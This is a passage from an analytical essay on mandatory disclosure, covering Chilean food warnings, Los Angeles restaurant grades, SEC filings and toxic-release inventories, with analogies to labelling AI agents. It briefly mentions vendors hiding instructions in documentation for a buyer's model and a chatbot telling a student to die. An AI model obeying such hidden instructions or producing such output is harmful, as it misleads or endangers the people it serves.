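Some forecasts assume much larger effects. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a 2021 review of 156 studies, estimated that nutrient warnings multiply the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, and traffic lights by 1.5. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study of England, drew on that review and assumed that traffic lights would cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 6.5% and warnings by 12.9%.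 The modellers also assumed that the effect would never fade, because they had no evidence on how it changes over time. Warnings may well work better than calorie counts, but given the French trial's results, a regulator should probably expect smaller effects than these.

### Chile and the cereals just under the limit

The French trial was too short for manufacturers to change their recipes, but Chile's labelling law has been in force long enough for them to do so. From June 2016, the law required a warning on the front of packaged foods with added sugar, salt or fat if they exceeded 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 calories per 100 grams, or similar limits for sodium or saturated fat. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and again in 2019.

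Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereals, about 60% of which received at least one warning. They used purchases made between 2015 and 2018 by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart's Chilean stores. To learn what people believed about each cereal without warnings, they asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where cereals carried no warnings, to estimate its sugar and calories.

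The warnings reduced demand most when they contradicted people's beliefs. Demand for cereals that people had wrongly thought healthy fell by 40% relative to cereals without a warning, and it stayed down. Demand for cereals that everyone knew were sugary, such as chocolate cereals, fell only slightly and temporarily.

Araya, Elberg and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior*, found something similar with a different design. Packets with warnings reached the shelves at different times, many weeks before the legal deadline, so the researchers could compare products that had the warning at the time with those that didn't. Demand fell for cereals but not for chocolates or cookies. The same law also restricted advertising to children and banned sales of labelled products in schools. This design helps separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of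 those measures, which a simple before-and-after comparison would mix together.

Many manufacturers also responded by changing their recipes to bring products just below a limit, creating a cluster that economists call bunching. On average, the sugar content of cereals fell by 11.5% and the calorie content by 2.8%.

Whether this is gaming depends on how much sugar the cereal had to begin with. If a manufacturer cuts sugar from 30 grams to 22.4, customers eat a quarter less sugar per bowl. Cutting it from 22.6 grams to 22.4 removes the same warning but barely changes how much sugar they eat. If a cereal with 40 grams would taste awful anywhere near the limit, its manufacturer has little reason to cut any sugar. A shopper who sees only whether there is a warning can't tell the 22.4-gram cereal from one with five grams.

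Even so, much of the benefit seems to have come from reformulation. Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to estimate how much the warnings benefited consumers, counting health, taste and price. If companies had changed neither recipes nor prices, the gain would have been worth 1.1% of spending on cereal. With both changes, it was 70% larger. The model also suggests that the limit that benefits shoppers most is lower than the one that informs them best, because a lower limit gives manufacturers more reason to change their products. In the model, the lower limit cut sugar intake by a further 38%. These figures depend on assumptions about taste and health, so they are less certain than the drop in demand.

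Prices of cereals without a warning rose by 5.5% relative to those with one, partly because healthier recipes were more expensive to make. But another team, cited by Barahona and colleagues, concluded that the prices of labelled products had risen, so the effect on prices is less settled than the effect on recipes.

The results also vary by type of food. *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond cereal and estimates that Chileans' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%, as consumers chose healthier products and manufacturers changed recipes. Bunching just below the label thresholds differed sharply between categories, probably because some foods are much harder to reformulate.

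Older studies also found changes in diets and recipes. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of many kinds of label. Labels reduced consumers' calorie intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%, and led manufacturers to cut the sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%.

The trans fat result is striking because people who never read a label benefited too. But it comes from only three studies, with an uncertainty range of 37.5% to 91.1%. Companies were also under pressure from doctors and lawyers over trans fat. The sodium figure comes from four studies. The reviewers did their search in 2014, before the Chilean law and the French trial.

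### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

It is harder to show that a disclosure made anyone healthier. For years the best evidence came from Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, which Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003).

Inspectors scored restaurants before Los Angeles introduced letter grades in 1998, but customers rarely saw the scores. Jin and Leslie found that after the change, inspection scores rose, revenue became sensitive to the grade, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. For the last result, they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the change. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole state equally. It assumes that without the grades, admissions in Los Angeles would have changed as they did in the rest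 of the state.

This almost perfect story became a standard example. The policy brief *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) used it to show how transparency can improve public health.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the evidence 16 years after the original study, extending the hospital records and adding illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Illness there was therefore unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They applied the original method to other Southern California counties that hadn't changed how they graded restaurants, and found a similar improvement.

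The reanalysis was about illness, so it doesn't affect the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But the rise in scores is hard to interpret, because restaurants may have become cleaner or inspectors may have become reluctant to give a publicly posted B. Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. An independent inspector makes a grade more credible, but is also the person a business argues with when it is a point short of a higher grade.

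The mistake is also instructive because the original study was careful by the standards of its field. If researchers had looked only at whether diners used the grades, nobody would have noticed that the health benefit was doubtful. Similarly, if more buyers read AI agents' system cards, that would be weak evidence that fewer payments were misdirected.

### Where the US front-of-pack proposal stands

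As of early December 2026, the FDA's front-of-pack label rule was still a proposal. Hogan Lovells' *OMB Releases Spring 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory Actions* reports that the agency took comments until May 2025 and planned a final rule for May 2026. In January 2026 it was still preparing options. Covington's *FDA Releases Its Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables and Guidance Agenda* (2026) quotes the agency as finding "widespread support" for a label but "varying opinions" on its content and design. By March, the law firm Keller and Heckman (2026) took comments from FDA leaders as a sign that the agency was reassessing the idea. The final rule was still on the federal agenda in July. Canada's compulsory front-of-pack symbol has already taken effect.

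The argument has partly moved from nutrient content to processing. On December 2, 2026, the Trump administration published a draft research definition of ultraprocessed food, based on ingredients such as artificial dyes and sweeteners. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the definition could inform future front-of-pack labels (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*). The two measures can easily give different results, since an artificially sweetened soft drink could be low in saturated fat, sodium and added sugar and still count as ultraprocessed.

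Susan Mayne, a former FDA official, sees no reason the agency couldn't have finished the nutrient rule first. In *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (2026), she also argues that a compulsory "ultraprocessed" label would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies say things. The definition is contested, and she notes that it would cover a yogurt thickened with pectin, a fibre found in fruit. The FDA has explicit legal authority for the factual Nutrition Facts panel, but a warning based on disputed science is harder to defend in court.

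The FDA's cost estimate also shows how much a label depends on manufacturers. The agency estimates that the rule would cost about $333 million a year and attributes 68% of that to reformulation, although it says reformulation is neither a requirement nor a goal. It does not estimate the benefits in dollars. Large companies would have three years to comply after the rule took effect, so American shoppers are unlikely to see the box on most packages before about 2030.

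### An agent is harder to label than a cereal

Food is easier to label accurately than an AI agent, for two reasons. Chemists have standard methods for measuring sodium, so two competent laboratories that test the same soup should get nearly the same figure. That figure also stays correct wherever the soup is eaten, until the manufacturer changes the recipe. An agent's failure rate depends on the customer's documents and permissions, and on the scaffold, as Bai and colleagues' attacks showed. A developer can also replace the model in an agent overnight without changing the product's name.

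A threshold would therefore be easier to game. Suppose a regulator awarded a green mark to any invoice agent that failed on fewer than two of 100 test invoices. An agent that fails on 3% of invoices in the long run would still pass by luck about one time in five. If its developer could run the test on five fresh batches and submit the best result, the agent would have about a two in three chance of getting the mark. An agent developer might only have to repeat the test, or train the agent on similar invoices, whereas a cereal manufacturer has to remove some sugar to lose a warning.

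Timing is also a problem because a company may choose an agent before anyone there looks up its mark, whereas diners pass a restaurant's grade on their way in.

The Chilean results are more encouraging because disclosure had its largest effect where people were confidently wrong, and a company buying its first agent probably has some mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do. Some of these beliefs concern facts that are more like an ingredient than a failure rate, such as whether an invoice agent can change a supplier's bank details without approval. That question has a yes-or-no answer, which a buyer could check in a trial account, though she would need to check again after an update.

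## Securities filings: who reads them and what they change

Company filings are a fairer test than food labels of whether mandatory disclosure works for professional readers. A shopper gives a cereal box a few seconds, but an investment fund may have millions of dollars at stake in one company and can pay analysts to study that company's annual report. Filings are also a good test of standard formats, because US law has prescribed their contents for decades.

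### How the US system works

A US company with publicly traded shares must file an annual report, called a Form 10-K, with the SEC. Every 10-K has the same numbered items, including risk factors, legal proceedings, management's discussion of results and the accounts. Since the early 1980s, the SEC's Regulation S-K has set out what the text must cover, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K*. The regulation's line items have no general exception for immaterial facts, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) points out, so companies often have to provide information that hardly matters to investors.

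Companies file the 10-K within 60 to 90 days of the end of their financial year, depending on their size. They file a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters, and an 8-K soon after certain events, such as a change of chief executive. All of these go into EDGAR, the SEC's free public database. An analyst who wants to compare the lawsuits against two companies therefore knows where to look, roughly when the information will appear and which heading it will be under. The finance manager comparing three invoice agents knows none of these things.

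Readers also have some reason to trust these filings. An outside auditor checks the accounts, and companies can be liable for material misstatements and misleading half-truths (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count*). A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. But the audit doesn't cover most of the text, so readers of the risk factors depend mainly on the company's fear of being sued.

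### What the mandate changed

It is hard to tell whether the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped investors, because Congress passed them during the Depression and they applied to every listed company at about the same time. The 1964 amendments allow a better comparison. They extended the disclosure rules from companies listed on an exchange to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers.

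In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) found that shares in the companies most affected by the law gained about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Investors apparently thought the requirements were worth having.

The result shows what investors would pay, but not whether they read the new reports or made better decisions with them. Some of the gain may have come from company insiders, if the rules made it harder for them to profit at other shareholders' expense. The amendments also brought these companies under rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so the gain can't be attributed to the reports alone. The value of a company's first standard report is also a poor guide to the value of adding a 200th page to it.

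Filings can also change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings. The federal mine safety agency already published those records, so the rule mainly brought them to the attention of investors, who could respond by selling their shares. This suggests that where an agent's safety figures appear matters, as well as whether they are public.

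### How the 10-K grew

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined the annual reports of 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reports also became more repetitive, harder to read and more like the previous year's. References to particular people, places, dates and amounts made up a smaller share of the text. BloombergQuint's *10-K Company Filings Are Actually Worth Reading*, which uses a different count, gives about 15,000 words in 1995 and more than 60,000 in 2017.

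Dyer and colleagues found that factors such as bigger companies, more complicated businesses and more lawsuits couldn't explain the trend. They then used a statistical method that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Of 150 topics, three accounted for nearly all the growth: asset valuation, internal financial controls and risk factors. Each expanded sharply in the year that a new rule on it took effect.

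Companies to which a rule was less relevant also wrote more, and their text was especially likely to be boilerplate. Disclosure rules for agents could have the same effect. If every developer must describe its "approach to payment security", the developer of an agent that can't make payments may write three paragraphs where one sentence would do. Dyer and colleagues don't claim that the extra text is useless, since they measured its characteristics and not its value to readers.

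Research on cybersecurity disclosures comes closer to measuring their value. Allmendinger and colleagues describe studies that found companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cyber risks regardless of their exposure. When every company gives the same warning, readers can't use it to tell which companies are more exposed.

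Warnings about AI may be going the same way. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks had risen from 4% to over 43%, and that many of the mentions were generic. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, a sixfold increase. Those companies' exposure to AI also grew, but probably by less than that.

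### Who opens the filings

EDGAR's servers record each request for a document. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) found from the records for 2003 to 2012 that investors requested the average public company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after it appeared. The median company had nine requests on the day of filing, according to their figure quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018).

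These counts understate readership in some ways, because many professionals get filings through services such as Bloomberg, and one analyst's download may inform thousands of clients. But people don't read everything they download, so the counts may also overstate it. Other research on the logs found that most users visited only a few times a quarter, while a small group visited almost daily and opened many filings.

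A filing can be useful even if few people read it. If a few well-funded investors read it carefully and trade on what they learn, the share price will soon reflect its contents, and everyone else can rely on the price. So it is more useful to check whether prices move when a filing contains bad news than to count its readers.

### Prices that missed the news

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) examined all the quarterly and annual reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014. It measured only how much each report's wording had changed from the company's corresponding report a year earlier, and ignored what the report said.

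One of their measures, cosine similarity, compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If no word occurs twice in either text, it equals the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths:

*similarity = shared words / √(words in text 1 × words in text 2)*

"We expect demand to increase" has five words. Adding "worldwide" before "demand" makes a six-word sentence that shares all five, so the two sentences have a similarity of 5/√30, or 0.91. "We expect weakness in sales" also has five words but shares only two with the first sentence, so their similarity is 2/√25, or 0.40.

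Each month, Cohen and colleagues ranked companies by how much their reports had changed and divided them into fifths. Buying shares in the fifth that had changed least and betting against the fifth that had changed most earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month more than standard risk factors would predict, or up to 7% a year. When they looked only at changes in the risk factors section, the figure was over 1.88% a month.

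Baxter, a medical products company, shows how this could happen. In its report for 2008, it wrote that it might face additional charges related to its Colleague infusion pump. In the next report, filed in February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the FDA 71% more often. The share price did not react. In late April the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

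Cohen and colleagues found that, across all companies, stock prices barely moved when a heavily changed report came out. They moved over the following months, as earnings or news stories revealed the problem. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, perhaps because shareholders are more likely to sue a company for leaving out bad news than for leaving out good news.

The most obvious explanation is that investors weren't comparing the reports. Cohen and colleagues checked this with EDGAR's logs. When more of the people who downloaded a report also downloaded the previous year's, the stock price reacted more on publication and less afterwards. Investors also took in changes more easily when the text itself made the comparison, with a phrase such as "compared to last year". Financial tables routinely print earlier years' figures beside the current ones, but the text usually doesn't compare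 years.

The figure of 1.88% a month comes from the best-performing section of the report and is less precise than the result for whole reports. The sample also ends in 2014, so investors have had years to copy the strategy, and many patterns of this kind weaken after publication. The finding that professional readers missed important changes for two decades is more reliable than any forecast of what the strategy would earn now.

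If fund managers overlook a changed sentence in a document about a company they invest in, a finance manager will probably overlook one in an agent's documentation. Similarity scores alone wouldn't be enough to alert her to the change. "The agent cannot change bank details" and "The agent can change bank details" have a similarity of 0.83, and in a 50,000-word document the same edit would barely lower the score.

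### Attempts to make filings easier to use

Since 1998 the SEC has required plain English in the most important parts of a prospectus, the document that offers new shares to investors. Companies must write those parts in short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. The SEC later applied the same standard to the risk factors in the 10-K. Yet Dyer and colleagues found that 10-Ks became less readable up to 2013, and that text on risk factors was among the least readable. The rule didn't reverse the trend, though the reports might have been worse without it.

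A rule about content might do more. Dyer and colleagues report that in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016), more specific disclosures led to stronger market reactions and better risk assessments by analysts. "We depend on a few suppliers" could appear in almost any report, while naming the suppliers and their shares of the company's purchases would give an analyst something to check. But companies may have good reasons to be vague, since a specific statement can help competitors and is easier to prove wrong in court. Cohen and colleagues cite research showing that companies update their cautionary language more when they are at greater risk of lawsuits, but fail to remove it when the risk declines.

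The SEC has also tried summaries. Since 2020, a company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages has had to add a summary of no more than two pages. For mutual funds, the SEC introduced a summary prospectus that investors could receive in place of the full one. Beshears, Choi and colleagues tested it in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2011) by giving people one version or the other and asking them to build a portfolio. They found no evidence that the summary changed people's choices, although it let them choose with less effort. Even people who would hold the funds for only a month didn't avoid those with an upfront sales fee, which they had almost no chance of earning back in that time. The summary included the fee, so length can't have been the main obstacle. Many probably didn't understand what the fee meant for a one-month investment.

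Since 2009 the SEC has phased in a requirement for companies to label the figures in their accounts with machine-readable codes from a shared list, in a format called XBRL. Each code identifies what a figure measures, such as revenue, and the tag also gives the period and currency. Software can then collect every company's revenue without interpreting the layout of each report. But companies may create their own codes when the standard ones don't fit, and figures with custom codes are harder to compare.

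Tags may also help some readers before others. Blankespoor, Miller and White, in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (2014), found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened around annual reports in the first year of tagging. Dealers tend to widen this gap when they fear the other party knows more, so investors with the right software may have gained an early advantage. Tagging also depends on shared definitions, such as accountants' agreement on what counts as revenue. A tag for an agent's "failure rate" would let software line up figures from three developers, but each figure would still come from a different test.

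### The SEC's proposals of 2026

The SEC now wants companies to disclose less. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a full review of Regulation S-K. In his statement, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he argued that the regulation produces a lot of immaterial information and repeated a Supreme Court justice's warning about burying shareholders in it.

On May 5, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports, which the US has required for more than five decades, with half-yearly ones on a new Form 10-S (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026). Two weeks later, it proposed extending lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies and giving the smallest ones more time to file. Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026) calls the package arguably the biggest change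 of its kind in a generation. In November, the SEC proposed simplifying the rules on executive pay and focusing them on a company's top executive and top finance officer. Atkins called the current rules "bloated", according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

The pay proposal is still open for comment, but the comment periods on the May proposals have closed. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) reported on September 1 that observers widely expected the SEC to adopt the May proposals soon, despite considerable opposition to half-yearly reports. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, was among the groups warning that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps.

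The research supports part of Atkins's case. Dyer and colleagues give good reason to think that companies could cut a lot of boilerplate without much loss. But shortening reports is different from making them optional or less frequent. The method in *Lazy Prices* depends on companies filing the same report at the same time each year, and companies are harder to compare if some report quarterly and others half-yearly. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, also expects more options to reduce standardization.

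An SEC proposal from September treats publication as if it were the same as use. Because the 10-K already contains the financial information, the SEC would no longer require companies to give shareholders a separate annual report, which Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*, calls the "glossy report". The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that the glossy version is easier to find and usually easier to read. Analysts would lose little, but a small shareholder who never uses EDGAR might lose the only version she reads.

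### When software does the reading

Perhaps none of this matters if a language model can read 60,000 words in seconds. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev used ChatGPT to summarize management's discussion of results and transcripts of calls with investors. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone better explained how share prices reacted. This suggests that much of the original text obscured the message. Tests on old documents can mislead because the model may have been trained on later news about how a company fared, but models have also improved a great deal since 2023.

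Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to find and classify statements about AI risk in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Few deployers could afford to have people read that many filings. On a sample of 100 passages, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

A model could go through all 21 documents for the finance manager's three invoice agents and list every statement about payment limits, or compare this month's manual with last month's and show that "cannot" has become "can". She would have to check the passages it cited, which might take half an hour instead of two days. This weakens the argument for keeping full documents short, because a developer could publish 200 pages of test results without overwhelming her if her software can find the relevant page.

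Even if buyers can use a model to summarize the documents, there is still a case for a short summary written by the developer. Every buyer would get the same summary, and the developer could be liable if it were misleading. A model's summary might vary with the buyer's software or questions. A buyer also has to know what to ask. If a buyer asks a model whether an agent is accurate, the answer may give the correct accuracy rate but omit that the agent can change bank details.

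Companies also adapt to software that reads their reports. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies expecting more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process. These companies also began to use fewer of the words that algorithms count as negative after Loughran and McDonald published a list of such words for financial texts in 2011. Newer models don't depend on word lists, so avoiding the listed words should be less effective, but companies still have an incentive to write in ways that influence the software. A dishonest vendor might even hide instructions in its documentation for the buyer's model to follow.

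Even a careful reader can't find facts that a company left out of its filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the filings with public records of AI incidents, events in which an AI system contributed to harm. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company didn't disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

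Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who would bear the harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the first type of risk but not the second. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to other people counts only if it is likely to cost the company money.

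These results depend on how one matches incidents to risks. If any mention of AI harm counted as disclosure, the share of undisclosed incidents would fall from 50% to 26%. But the matching was generous in one respect, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general.

Coverage was best for system failures, which deployers mostly worry about, but even these disclosures may be of little practical use to them. In its annual report of January 2026, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". An investor learns from this that such problems could affect Meta's business, but a company about to give an agent access to its email needs to know how often prompt injection attacks succeed. The warning doesn't include that rate, so a model can't extract it.

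A model can't determine from filings alone whether a plausible claim is true. In January 2025, the SEC charged Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, with making misleading statements about an AI product that took drive-through orders. According to the SEC, Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. A model summarizing Presto's filings would probably have repeated the claim, which anyone with access to the order logs could have seen was false.

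## Pollution inventories: public pressure, thresholds and accuracy

Pollution inventories are public databases of what each industrial site releases. They test whether disclosure can work when most of the people it should protect never read it. Investment funds can pay people to read company filings, but few neighbours of a chemical plant have the time or training to study its emissions, and most can't easily move away. The inventories also show what companies do when the number they have to publish is an imperfect measure of harm.

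### How the Toxics Release Inventory works

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the inventory, and more than 21,000 facilities reported to it for 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*.

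Under the reporting rules described in EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025), a facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry or the federal government, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and exceeds the threshold for any of more than 800 listed chemicals and chemical categories. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the facility makes or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in another way, such as to clean equipment. The thresholds are much lower for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including a tenth of a gram for dioxins.

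These thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not how much escapes. A plant that cleans its equipment with 9,000 pounds of a solvent and lets all of it evaporate doesn't have to report, while one that uses 11,000 pounds and captures nearly all of it does.

Plants above a threshold file a form for each chemical by July 1 of the following year. The form lists the pounds released to air, water and land, and the amounts the plant recycled, treated, burned for energy or sent elsewhere. Plants don't have to take new measurements for the TRI. They must use suitable monitoring data if they already have it, and otherwise they make "reasonable estimates". For example, a plant might take the amount of solvent it bought, subtract what ended up in its products and waste drums, and assume the rest evaporated.

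A senior manager must certify that the estimates are reasonable. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) warns that the agency may fine a plant that ignores monitoring data it has, leaves out a major source of emissions, or makes a serious error and has no record of how it calculated the figure.

EPA then puts the data online, where anyone can look up a plant. Every plant reports the same chemicals in the same units for the same year, so a resident can compare two factories' toluene emissions directly. The finance manager can't compare two agents' failure rates this way. But the data arrive slowly. The dataset behind EPA's analysis of 2023 went online in October 2024, and the analysis followed in August 2025.

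### Why releases fell

Releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) fell by 54% over the 25 years to 2023, while the US economy grew by 75%. The TRI doesn't require anyone to pollute less, but EPA describes public disclosure as a strong incentive to do so. These figures alone don't show how much of the fall the TRI caused.

Nobody kept a national record of toxic releases before the TRI began, so researchers can't compare releases before and after it, as Mathios did with salad dressing sales and the labelling law. Many of the same plants also need permits that limit what they put into the air or rivers, so some of them would have cut their releases without a public database.

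Much of the recent decline also comes from a few industries. According to EPA (2024), the largest part of the fall in total releases up to 2022 came from metal mines, which put less waste on land, and the 26% fall in air releases came mainly from electric utilities. A mine's waste depends largely on how much rock it digs up and what the ore contains. Utilities have closed many coal plants because gas became cheaper and air pollution rules became stricter. Public pressure may have contributed, but it probably wasn't the main cause in either industry. Releases from manufacturers, which make up 88% of reporting facilities, have fallen by a more modest 15% since 2014, according to EPA.

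The totals also change when the reporting rules change. Reported releases rose by 1% from 2021 to 2022 because many natural gas processing plants had to report for the first time. Those plants may not have released any more than before. EPA therefore advises comparing only years with the same reporting requirements.

Companies can also lower their figures without lowering their pollution. Fung and colleagues note that some made only "paper" changes, by changing how they estimated or defined their releases, and that others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic. Fung and colleagues still concluded that disclosure had led manufacturers to reduce their releases overall.

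### Share prices on the day of publication

As Bui observes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, the existing evidence on disclosure's role consisted mainly of event studies of share prices. An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value by comparing the share's return that day with the return one would have expected:

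*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the share usually moves with the market. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, the share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. When the market rises by 0.5%, the share should therefore rise by 0.6%. If the share falls by 0.3% instead, its abnormal return is −0.9%, a loss of $9 million for a company worth $1 billion.

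EPA published the first TRI data in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the figures were news to both journalists and investors. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and shares in the reporting companies had negative abnormal returns, with an average first-day loss of $4.1 million per company. This was small for a large manufacturer, but investors had evidently learned something and may have expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter regulation.

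Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the emissions data were published later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. This is roughly what the action cycle predicts, with investors as the users of the information.

The result has other possible explanations. Share prices respond to surprises, and a company with surprisingly high emissions might just have had an unusually bad year, so its figures would have improved anyway. It might also have neglected cheap ways to cut pollution that its competitors had already used. The reductions, like the original figures, were also based on the companies' own estimates.

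Researchers agree less about whether residents respond. Fung and colleagues point out that home buyers would need the data while considering a purchase, but estate agents' offices don't display it. Sanders acknowledges earlier findings that TRI data didn't influence what households do, but his own study of house prices found that additional TRI data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. If investors and journalists respond, companies may face pressure even if most residents are unaware of the figures.

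### Plants that drop below the threshold

A reporting threshold can make a small improvement look like a huge one. Suppose plants have to report their releases of a solvent only when their use of it reaches a threshold of 10,000 pounds a year. Ten plants each use 10,500 pounds to clean equipment, and 3,000 pounds of it evaporates at each plant, so they report total releases of 30,000 pounds. The next year, each plant's use and releases both fall by 5%. The ten plants still release 28,500 pounds, but each now uses only 9,975 pounds and no longer has to report, so the total in the database falls to zero.

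Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that plants dropping below the reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Releases there may still have fallen, but adding up the published figures would overstate the improvement.

A plant near the threshold might use slightly less of a chemical to avoid the paperwork, much as Chilean manufacturers cut just enough sugar to avoid a warning. A cereal that loses its warning still lists its sugar content on the back, but when a plant stops reporting a solvent, readers can't tell from the TRI alone whether it has stopped using the solvent or still releases thousands of pounds.

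### When pounds fall and hazard rises

Even a complete and accurate count of pounds may be a poor guide to harm, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. EPA's *TRI and Estimating Potential Risk* describes a simple correction. EPA gives each chemical a toxicity weight, based on the effect on human health that occurs at the lowest dose, and calculates hazard as

*hazard = pounds released × toxicity weight*

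Suppose a factory replaces most of a mild solvent with a smaller amount of a stronger one. The weights in this example are invented.

| | Solvent A (weight 2) | Solvent B (weight 40) | Total pounds | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50,000 lb | 0 lb | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| After | 20,000 lb | 5,000 lb | 25,000 | 240,000 |

The factory can truthfully announce that it has halved its toxic releases, although their hazard has more than doubled. If solvent B weren't on EPA's list, the database would be even more misleading, because both pounds and hazard would appear to have fallen by 60%.

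Risk depends on exposure as well as hazard, since a chemical harms people only if it reaches them. The same release is likely to do more harm next to a school than in a desert. An EPA computer model also accounts for what happens to a chemical in the environment and how many people live nearby. EPA recommends using the model's unitless score only for comparisons and for deciding what to investigate further.

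The choice of measure matters because companies respond to whichever one attracts attention. If newspapers rank factories by total pounds, a manager gains most by cutting the heaviest waste, which may be fairly harmless. Fung and colleagues suggest that chemical companies may not realize that a community upset about "toxic releases" is mainly worried about carcinogens. Intermediaries such as local environmental groups can add to the confusion by exaggerating a threat to attract members.

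### Checking the reports against the air

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals measured at EPA monitoring stations. Large drops in reported emissions didn't always coincide with similar drops in measured concentrations.

They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, the first digits follow a pattern called Benford's law. The share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

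*log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

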